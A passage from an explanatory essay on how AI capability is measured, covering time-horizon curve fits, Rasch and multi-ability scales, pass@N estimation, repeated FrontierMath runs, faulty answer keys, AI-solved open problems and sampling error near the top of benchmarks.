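where α is the AI model's ability, β is a slope that all the models share, and t is the human time in minutes. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's formula f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of short sections joined together, and required only that it never go down as tasks get longer. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model, without beating the straight line. Sharing one curve lets all 26 models help to determine its shape.

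The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is therefore barely harder for AI than one that takes 2 minutes.

To calculate a model's time horizon, the analyst finds the difficulty at which the model has a 50% chance of success, then uses the curve of difficulty against task length to convert that difficulty into minutes. Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability becomes a large gain in minutes. Suppose each doubling of task length adds 0.1 units of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is flat, and 1 unit elsewhere. Going from a 2-minute to a 30-minute horizon then takes 0.39 units of ability, and going from 30 minutes to 7.5 hours takes 3.9. Both are fifteenfold gains and look equally large on METR's chart.

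These slopes are invented, but the real pattern is similar. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In their fit, models with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

They fitted the new curves to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every family. Both new curves beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, including GPT-4o. For most individual AI models, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

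For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat region matters more for earlier time horizons than for recent ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, only that each tenfold increase was an equal achievement.

They also plotted the ability α without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their fuller model did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on a single scale than of the length of task a model can do.

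Their data stop at tasks of about 30 hours. The much longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update could contain another flat stretch or a steep one, and a straight-line fit wouldn't show either.

### Human labels and model failures

The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well over METR's whole range, from seconds to 30 hours. Other human labels of difficulty predict it much less well within ordinary benchmarks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the Rasch formula to estimate the difficulty of every question in six datasets from the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset. It then compared these estimates with human ratings, school grade levels and simple signs of difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps in a solution.

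Most rank correlations with difficulty were close to zero. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.) The two highest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But the correlation for the number of steps was −0.08 in MATH, and the correlation for answer length was −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions.

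Kordi and colleagues checked the model-derived order of difficulty against Qwen3 models, which had played no part in the estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. Models therefore seem to share an order of difficulty that these human labels mostly don't reflect.

This doesn't prove that people and models find different questions hard. Answer length is a poor guide to difficulty for people too, and a stronger test would compare the models' failures with those of people who answered the same questions. Each dataset also covers a limited range of difficulty, which lowers correlations. For example, METR would find almost no relationship between how long a task takes people and AI success if it used only tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

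Kordi and colleagues also trained seven language models on one tenth of a dataset at a time, with the questions grouped by difficulty. The models improved most on questions close in difficulty to those they had trained on, and less as the gap grew. When the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse than it had been without it. If hard questions only required more of the same skill as easy ones, training on the hard ones should have helped more reliably with the rest.

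METR found a weak link between how long questions take people and how often AI models answer them correctly when it applied its method to questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR doubted the time horizon was a sound measure for these questions. A question about one detail in a long video may take a person an hour of watching without being difficult in any other way.

The link between task length and success is weak in much ordinary office work too. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI output on over 6,000 kinds of work task from a US government database of occupations. An output counted as a success if a rater with experience of the job thought a manager would accept it without edits. On average, 60% succeeded, and making a task ten times as long lowered that rate by only about 6.6 percentage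 points. If success fell as steeply with length as it typically does for the 2025 models in METR's data, the same change would lower a 60% success rate to between 13% and 19%.

In about half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues couldn't distinguish the effect of task length from zero. In the others, a tenfold increase in length lowered success by 3.5 to 9.7 points. The workers estimated the task lengths themselves. Errors in those estimates would make the curve look flatter than it is, but they would have to be very large to explain the whole difference from METR's results.

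A time horizon means little on such a flat curve. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their data, the success rate is 80% for tasks of under three seconds and 50% for tasks of about 100 hours. They report that the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. But doubling the task length lowers success by only about 2 points on their curve, so models need to improve by only about 2 points to double their time horizon. They also describe the trend as a rise of 8 to 10 points a year in the success rate, which is easier to interpret.

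The results show that, for office tasks, the time a person needs is a poor measure of difficulty for AI, since a short legal question may be harder than a long routine report. They don't rule out a single scale of difficulty for AI.

### Several abilities instead of one

Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026) replace the single scale with ratings of each question on 18 demands. Eleven are for cognitive skills, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and its volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to answer it. METR uses that time as its whole scale, but here it determines only one of the 18 demands. Ten simple additions that count as a single item have more volume than one addition but don't require better arithmetic.

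Each demand has levels from 0 to 5 and above, with written descriptions and examples. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on each demand using only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level. They plot the model's success rate against the level of that demand and define its ability as the level at which the success rate is 50%. This gives the model 18 separate difficulty frontiers, one for each demand. Unlike ability estimates in item response theory, these frontiers don't depend on which other models took the test.

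Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four demands, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second demand is only 2 and the question requires 4. Comparing the averages would wrongly predict success, since the model's mean ability is 2.25 and the question's mean demand is 1.25.

If difficulty has several scales, some pairs of problems can't be ranked in the same order for every model. For example, a problem that needs level 4 knowledge and level 1 reasoning is harder for some models than one that needs level 1 knowledge and level 4 reasoning, and easier for others. One problem is harder than another for every model only if it demands at least as much on every scale and more on at least one. A record on a mixed test therefore depends partly on how the test's designers weighted the different demands.

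The 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested had different strengths. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did better on logic, quantities and picking out relevant information. Even some fairly small reasoning models had this advantage, though they knew less than large models. A single scale is probably good enough for comparing a 2022 model with a 2026 one, since almost every ability has improved, but it is less reliable for comparing two models from the same month.

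Zhou and colleagues tested the demand ratings by using them to predict which questions each model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked question the model solved has a higher prediction than a randomly picked question it missed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The demand ratings scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks.

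They also compare these results with the average score, which gets 0.5. This comparison is not very informative, because an average gives the same prediction for every question and so always gets 0.5. A comparison with a single difficulty rating per question would be more useful. Zhou and colleagues come closest to this when they report that six of the demands predict almost as well as all 18. Six is still more than one, but the result suggests that the number 18 reflects a choice about how to describe the questions rather than a discovery about AI.

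The predictions also come from a separate program rather than directly from the 18 abilities. This program learns from each model's past answers which combinations of demands lead to failure, so the results support the ratings more than they support the 50% points. The predictions' accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for the reasoning models, partly because, according to Zhou and colleagues, too few questions were hard enough to make those models fail.

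Researchers have not settled how many abilities underlie benchmark scores. The *ADELE technical blog* lists three statistical analyses that found three, one and two abilities, respectively. It attributes the disagreement partly to the changing set of AI systems in each analysis. A new way of training models can separate skills that used to improve together, as happened with knowledge and reasoning.

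### Rankings and sizes of gain

Even if one scale did describe all models well, its units might not mean much. Lewis argues that benchmark scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. The Rasch formula makes it easy to see why. Instead of ability θ and difficulty b, an analyst could use A = exp(θ) and B = exp(b). The chance of success is then

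P = A / (A + B)

which gives exactly the same predictions. Three models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale are evenly spaced. On the second scale they are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and the second gap is almost three times the first. Progress that looks steady on one scale looks exponential on the other, and no set of right and wrong answers can show which is correct.

Analysts could settle the matter by agreeing to use the first scale, on which equal steps multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. The first of Lewis's two objections is that the spacing between models depends on the assumed curve, and in particular on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. Mokken scaling drops that assumption and yields only a ranking.

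Changing the curve for all benchmarks at once makes little difference. Lewis cites a comparison by the index's designers in which a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve. Data can sometimes show which curve fits better, as when chess statisticians switched to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. But AI benchmarks have few reliable results near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most.

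Lewis's second objection, which would apply even to a perfect scale, is that equal steps in the odds of answering test questions correctly may not be equal steps in anything people care about. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter more than all the earlier gains. For scientific discovery, the step from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally may matter most.

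The index appears to accelerate in 2024, but a change in the tests might have made steady progress look faster. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that new models were then learning to do. WeirdML, a single benchmark that can't change in this way, shows no acceleration. But Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the formula is designed to adjust for steeper benchmarks and may have done so correctly.

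Epoch AI, by contrast, describes its index as linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities need not increase linearly with the index. When the index was launched, for example, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

We can at least ask people how impressive they find a model, and an early version of the index matched people's impressions poorly. It made the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people were less impressed by the later jump. Its designers suggested that there were too few scores for early models, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable. Both explanations are reasonable, but they leave no independent evidence that the index's units are equal.

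Some commenters on Lewis's post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accept the argument but find it less damaging than Lewis does. One says that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with it. Another says that the index and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, as the two versions of the Rasch formula do. A third points out that no temperature scale suits every purpose either, since one degree matters far more to someone working near absolute zero than to an astronomer studying stars. This commenter says that in practice engineers look for measurements that predict the particular outcome they need.

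Epoch AI provides a way to convert a value on its index into an expected score on each benchmark. New results can show that these predictions are wrong, but no result could show that a 10-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the index.

Lewis thinks the sizes of gaps have some meaning. People can often tell that one gap is much larger than another, even without a proper unit, and a measure that badly contradicts these judgments is probably a poor one.

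## Problems solved at least once

Testers can count the problems a model solves at least once in several tries without labeling the problems by difficulty, so the count works even if difficulty doesn't form a single scale. But the count depends heavily on the number of tries and the number of hard problems in the test, so it can rise without any change in the model.

### Pass@N and how to estimate it

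*Pass@N* is the share of a test's items that a model solves at least once in N runs. Pass@1 is the expected average score on a single run. If a model's success rate on an item is p and its runs are independent, it has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of solving the item at least once in N runs. Pass@N is the average of these chances over the items.

Testers don't know p exactly. The obvious approach is to run the model n times, count the successes, c, and use c/n in place of p. But this gives estimates that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. The paper uses a different formula for each item:

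estimate = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

Here C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N runs from n, and C(n − c, N) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The formula gives the chance that N runs picked at random from the n include at least one success. Suppose a model solves an item in 2 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Using the observed 20% success rate directly gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

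A smaller example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose the true success rate is 50%, so pass@2 is 75%, and the tester makes two runs. Both succeed a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and neither succeeds a quarter of the time. The obvious approach gives 100%, 75% and 0% in these cases, which averages to 62.5%. The formula gives 100%, 100% and 0%, which averages to the correct 75%.

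The formula can't estimate pass@N when N is larger than the number of runs the tester has made. Any forecast beyond that point needs extra assumptions.

### More tries and more hard problems

Under the Rasch formula, a model has a 1.8% chance of solving an item four units harder than its ability. In a single run, it has a 17% chance of solving at least one such item if the test contains 10 of them, and an 84% chance if the test contains 100. The hardest item the same model solves will therefore probably be at that level on the longer test, but not on the shorter one.

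Ten runs on each of the 10 items would also give an 84% chance of solving at least one, if the model has a 1.8% chance on every item in every run. But a 1.8% average could also mean that the model always solves about one such item in 55 and never solves the others. In that case, repeating the 10 items leaves the chance at 17%, while a test with 100 items still gives 84%. More items raise the chance of solving at least one in both cases, but more runs do so only if the model's results vary from run to run.

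The Rasch formula also gives a rough idea of how fast a record rises with more tries. For an item much harder than the model's ability, the chance of success is about exp(−(b − θ)), where b is the item's difficulty and θ the model's ability. Suppose a test has M items for each unit of difficulty, continuing far above the model's level, and the model makes N independent runs on each. The expected number of successes on items harder than b is then about MN × exp(−(b − θ)). This equals 1 when

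b = θ + ln(MN)

so the record will usually be somewhere near that difficulty. Ten times as many items or runs raises it by ln 10, about 2.3 units. An improvement in ability that multiplied the model's odds of success by ten on every item would raise it by the same amount. The record for "any model" has this problem too, because each new model adds more tries.

### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Epoch AI measured the effect of repeated runs in its October 2025 study of FrontierMath, using the 290 private problems in the three lower tiers. It ran GPT-5 on each problem 32 times, with ten times the usual limit on output. It also used 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had done and Epoch AI had graded.

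| Runs (N) | GPT-5 pass@N | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent pass@N | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points | 34% | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

On FrontierMath, the gain in pass@N shrank by about one point with each doubling of N. On some other benchmarks, pass@N had risen in proportion to the logarithm of N, so every doubling added the same number of points. With that pattern, enough runs would eventually have solved every FrontierMath problem. Extending the FrontierMath trend gives GPT-5 another half a point from 64 runs and nothing after that. Epoch AI's rough conclusion was that GPT-5's pass@N would level off below 50%.

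As a check, Epoch AI randomly picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. It solved none of them. A problem with a 3% success rate would go unsolved in 100 runs only about 5% of the time, so most of the ten were probably harder than that for GPT-5. But the result is consistent with a success rate of either zero or slightly above it. In Epoch AI's example, a model has a 50% chance of getting each of a problem's ten steps right. The model would solve the whole problem in about one run in a thousand, and would need about 709 runs to have a 50% chance of solving it at least once. Epoch AI would still count that problem as within reach.

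### Why the gains shrink

The shape of a pass@N curve depends on how success rates vary among the items. GPT-5's results on FrontierMath were fairly consistent from one run to the next. A typical run solved about 85 problems, or 29%, and a second run added only about 16 more, or 5.4 points, so two runs usually had about 69 solved problems in common. If GPT-5 had a 29% chance on every problem, a second run would add 21 points and 32 runs would solve nearly everything.

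After N runs, a model has probably solved most of the problems on which its success rate is well above 1/N, and few of those on which it is well below. Going from 16 to 32 runs therefore mainly adds problems with success rates of a few percent. GPT-5's shrinking gains mean that it had fewer of these problems than problems it solved a quarter or half of the time. pass@N would keep rising with the logarithm of N only if about as many problems had success rates between 1% and 2% as between 2% and 4%, and likewise for each halving below that.

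Repeated runs can also reverse the ranking of two models. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with three problems. One set of success rates is 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the other is 5%, 10% and 25%. If these belonged to two models, the first would average 53% on a single run and the second 13%. According to the paper, the second overtakes the first at roughly 20 runs, but the formula gives 11. By 100 runs, the second has a pass@N of nearly 100%, while the first is at 70% because it rarely solves the first problem.

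### Combining every model's runs

Epoch AI then pooled all 127 runs it had on file, from GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and various other models. Across these runs, the models solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved in at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because only it could search the web.

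To estimate the most that these models could ever solve, Epoch AI extended the curves for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which added 7 points to the 57%. It assumed that the other models together would add another 6, for a limit of 70%. This limit is, if anything, too high, because it counts all these gains as separate problems and some would surely overlap.

How the curves are extended matters more. ChatGPT Agent's gain from doubling the number of attempts fell from 6.9 to 4.0 points over three further doublings. A drop of about one point per doubling fits these figures, and a drop of about 17% fits nearly as well. The first pattern would add about 6 more points and the second about 20. For GPT-5, whose curve flattened sooner, switching from the first pattern to the second raises the limit by only about 4 points. Epoch AI called its limit guesswork and acknowledged that pass@N might keep rising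 very slowly forever.

### What later models solved

Epoch AI expected later models to reliably solve the 57% of problems that had been solved at least once, and projected that a single run would score 70% in the first half of 2026. It proposed treating gains on those problems as better reliability and gains on the rest as new capability.

GPT-5.4 Pro's later score of 50% on these tiers could have come entirely from previously solved problems. Claude Fable 5's score of about 87% is harder to explain that way. Even if it solved every problem in the 57%, the other 30 points would have to come from problems that no earlier run had solved. (Epoch AI's 70% limit was for the models of 2025, so a better score by a later model doesn't contradict it.)

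But the test had changed. The June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). In the three lower tiers, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five. In its 2025 study, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and allowed for errors in 10%.

If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, however many times it tries, so the problem looks too hard for it. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the flattening in GPT-5's curve, and why it failed some of the ten problems another 100 times.

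Faulty problems could have a large effect on the scores. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. Suppose a third of the 290 problems were faulty and no model got credit for any of them. The models of 2025 would then have solved 165 of the 193 sound problems, or 85%, which is close to Fable 5's later score. This is an extreme assumption, since a model can get credit on an ambiguous problem by choosing the intended reading. Even so, the 30-point gain could come mostly from new capability or mostly from better marking.

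Results for each problem before and after the corrections would settle this, but the published totals don't show which problems account for the gains. The closest thing to a direct check is the comparison between MathArena's two Apex sets, which gave only weak evidence that earlier successes help predict which problems will become easy.

AI models went from solving almost none of the Tier 4 problems to solving almost all of them in 14 months. When the tier appeared in July 2025, all model runs combined had solved only three problems, according to a QbitAI article carried by Sina (2026). Two runs of GPT-5 Pro later solved eight different problems between them, by Epoch AI's count. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the only problem in the revised tier that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had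 looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

We can't tell from these results whether early successes predict later ones, because Astra solved nearly every problem in the tier, whether or not it had been solved early on. Scores from the months in between would be a better test. As with Apex, the many early failures were a poor predictor of later ones, though Epoch AI had warned that AI might not solve some of the tier's problems for decades.

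### Forecasting rare successes from a smaller sample

In the Rasch example, the record rose with the logarithm of the number of tries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, explains when to expect such a pattern. If the pattern appears, an analyst can use a small sample to forecast the largest value in a much bigger one.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this idea to harmful outputs. Each query has some chance of leading the model to produce the harmful output. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest such chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, as a model might receive in public use. The same reasoning could apply to a benchmark, with hard items in place of queries and correct solutions in place of harmful outputs.

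Their main method concentrates on the upper tail, the queries with the highest chances. On a suitable scale, the share of queries above a given level falls by a constant factor with each step up. For example, one query in 10 might be above level 1 and one in 100 above level 2. If the pattern continues, one in 10,000 is above level 4, so the highest of 10,000 queries should be near level 4. A sample of 100 would contain only about one query above level 2, so any estimate beyond that level assumes that the pattern continues.

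*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the general formula for the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds a threshold:

chance = 1 − F^n

where F is the share of queries at or below the threshold. If 1.8% of queries are above it, F is 0.982, and the formula gives the familiar 17% for 10 queries and 84% for 100.

Jones and colleagues compared their method with one that assumes a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The table shows the average size of the forecast errors on a logarithmic scale.

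| Test queries | Upper-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 2.33 |

If these are natural logarithms, the upper-tail method was typically wrong by a factor of about four with 1,000 queries, and the log-normal method by a factor of about ten. Using ten times as many queries helped the upper-tail method a good deal but barely helped the log-normal method, because more data can't correct its assumption about the shape of the tail.

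Forecasting a model's record on hard problems would be more difficult. The test items would need to be a random sample of the problems the model will be given later, but benchmark designers choose items deliberately. The analyst would also need a good estimate of the success rate on each item, but a model with a 1% chance of solving an item will fail all of 32 runs 72% of the time. Finally, further runs may eventually stop producing newly solved problems. GPT-5's flattening curve on FrontierMath may be a sign of this, although faulty answer keys would produce the same curve.

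### Solved open problems

Solving an open problem sets a record for people as well as for AI, because nobody has solved it before. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported in early December 2026 that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. One of the 2026 results was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

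The analysis ranked problems by how often papers mention them. This is a reasonable measure of how much mathematicians care about a problem, and it stops an AI company from choosing a favourable list. But mentions measure fame better than difficulty. Solving a problem also leads to more papers that mention it, so the ranking is fairest if it uses only papers published before the solutions appeared.

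Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This does not support the possible objection that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single case and may reward searching more than understanding.

Mathematicians compiled the older lists before AI could solve any of the problems on them, so using these lists avoids the question of when to count mentions. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used several, including Hilbert's problems, the Millennium Prize problems, Stephen Smale's list and Ben Green's list of 100. From January to mid-August 2026, AI helped solve three problems from these lists, one of which was half of a two-part problem. Most of the wave came after that, so the two counts don't conflict.

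The date a problem is marked as solved can also be misleading. Mathematician Thomas Bloom's website tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of them had been solved years earlier and nobody had noticed. Counting status changes would therefore overstate the number of new discoveries.

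Even with an ideal list, the count of 32 reflects both that models became much better at mathematics and that people with access to them made far more attempts. The list gives the number of problems that could have been solved but not the number of attempts, which is much harder to find.

### What is known about failed attempts

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao remarked, "Successes are announced and failures are not," which *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes as a reason for its own test. OpenAI's announcement of ten new results in August 2026 is an example, and the estimates of its success rate are hearsay. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get the ten results, a success rate of 2%. A comment in the newsletter Understanding AI guessed 1% to 5%, and added that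 OpenAI's Noam Brown had mentioned failed attempts on the Millennium Prize problems.

OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it published papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted.

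OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Because this is an average over results, it doesn't show how much computing the failures used. The effort also varied. Leech and colleagues note that the most striking result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more than three hours. The published total of 4,000 doesn't show how hard the failed problems were or how many times the model tried each one.

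Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI models on 68 conjectures. Bloom chose them from the 652 Erdős problems then open, looking for the most difficult and interesting. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

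They then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved three more.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| #74, on graphs that are nearly bipartite | 6 of 6 |
| #126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 |
| #1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 |
| #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture on trees in graphs | 1 of 3 |
| #571, on the sizes of graphs that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 |
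| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

As on FrontierMath, most problems were solved either on every attempt or on none. Astra solved two every time, finding three distinct solutions to each, and never solved 56 others in two to five attempts. Extra attempts made a difference only on the other three. By the pass@N formula, its estimated chance of solving #548 at least once is 33% in one attempt and 67% in two. These estimates are very rough because they come from only three attempts, and the varying budgets make them rougher still.

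The original run cost about $20,000 and solved two conjectures, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five. Reporting only the five solutions would overstate the model's success under the fixed budget by a factor of two and a half.

A few other projects have also published the number of problems they tried.

| Project | Problems tried | Solved | How the problems were chosen |
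|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | 68 | 2 (3%) | For difficulty and interest |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 68 | 5 (7%) | The same |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, all AI systems | 50 | 3 (6%) | A program must be able to check the answer |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | about 234 (6%) | By OpenAI |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' proof-search agent | 353 statements | 9 (3%) | Volunteers had already written them in Lean |

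The similar percentages are mostly a coincidence, because the problems and budgets differ so much. Some of the problems may not be solvable in the required form. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate of 10% to 40% for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which would make three successes 7% to 10% of the solvable problems. Their own test has the opposite bias, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

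First Proof avoids unsolvable problems by using ones that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Its October 2026 round (First Proof, 2026) gave five AI systems the same ten problems and 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine, for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system, so the combined score was 100%, although no single system solved all ten.

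Open problems will be hard to use for checking whether a first success predicts reliable success later. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may be trained on it, and a model that then solves the problem every time may only be reproducing the published proof. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing models only on conjectures that were still unsolved when their training data ended. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes problems solved before then, which are the ones the check needs.

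Records of failures don't have this weakness, and they are becoming easier to find. The website Left to Solve lists more than 57,000 open problems for AI agents to attempt, and its "graveyard" page explains why each rejected attempt failed. Contributors choose which problems to try, so the site's overall failure rate wouldn't be very informative, but repeated failures on the same problem would provide a baseline for later models.

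## Errors at the hard end of a test

A record may depend on a single success, and a difficulty frontier near the top of a test may depend on a dozen or so hard items. An average score spreads each mistake over the whole test, so a lucky answer or a wrong label that hardly changes the average can move the record by a whole level. Some errors push a result up and others push it down, but they don't reliably cancel out.

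| Source of error | Record | 50% frontier | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few hard items | Too low | Too high or too low | Little effect |
| Few runs | Too low | Too high or too low | Too high or too low |
| Noisy difficulty labels | Too high | Too high for the strongest models | No effect |
| Slips on easy items | No effect | Too high for the strongest models | No error, since the slips are real |
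| Hard items that suit one model | Too high | Too high | Slightly too high |
| False successes | Too high, sometimes by a lot | Too high | Slightly too high |
| Wrong answer keys | Too low if they affect the hardest items | Too low | Too low |

### Few items near the frontier

METR measured a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12.5 times the bottom, a difference of about 3.6 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time, the leading models' time horizons take 13 months to grow that much.

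METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. A program randomly draws a new set of task families from the originals, with repeats allowed, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the tasks within each family and the runs on each task, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval, which shows how much the estimated horizon depends on the tasks METR happened to include.

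The interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further up than down because the set has no tasks longer than 30 hours. If a random draw leaves out several of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task, where there are no results to constrain it. The model's many successes on shorter tasks keep the horizon from falling very far.

Most of the set's 228 tasks are much too easy to help measure Opus 4.6's horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the model succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and 94% of the time on tasks of between 16 minutes and about an hour. The post concludes that the shortest tasks add almost no information about the horizon. By the usual measure of item information, all 82 together give about as much information as six or seven tasks that the model has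 a 50% chance of solving. A reply to the post agreed that Opus 4.6's true horizon was beyond what this task set could accurately measure, but argued that differences between models were still generally significant.

That argument is reasonable, because the models attempt the same tasks. If the eight-hour tasks in the set are unusually easy, the test will overestimate every strong model's horizon. But METR says the error bars on comparisons are only a bit smaller, and it sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

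A shortage of hard items also keeps the record low. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the set that are estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. A model that does this well has few harder tasks left in the test on which to set a new record, even if it could solve harder ones elsewhere.

Most of this uncertainty is hard to see in the average score. METR's error bars on horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. On the line Lewis found between horizons and average scores, a factor of two in horizon corresponds to only about 6 percentage points in average score.

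### Few runs

If a model fails every one of n independent runs on an item, the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model with this success rate would fail all n runs 5% of the time.

| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a model fails all n runs on a problem, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about 20. The public Deep Think model failed all ten runs on each of two olympiad problems, so the limit for each is 26%. At that rate, another ten runs would include at least one success 95% of the time.

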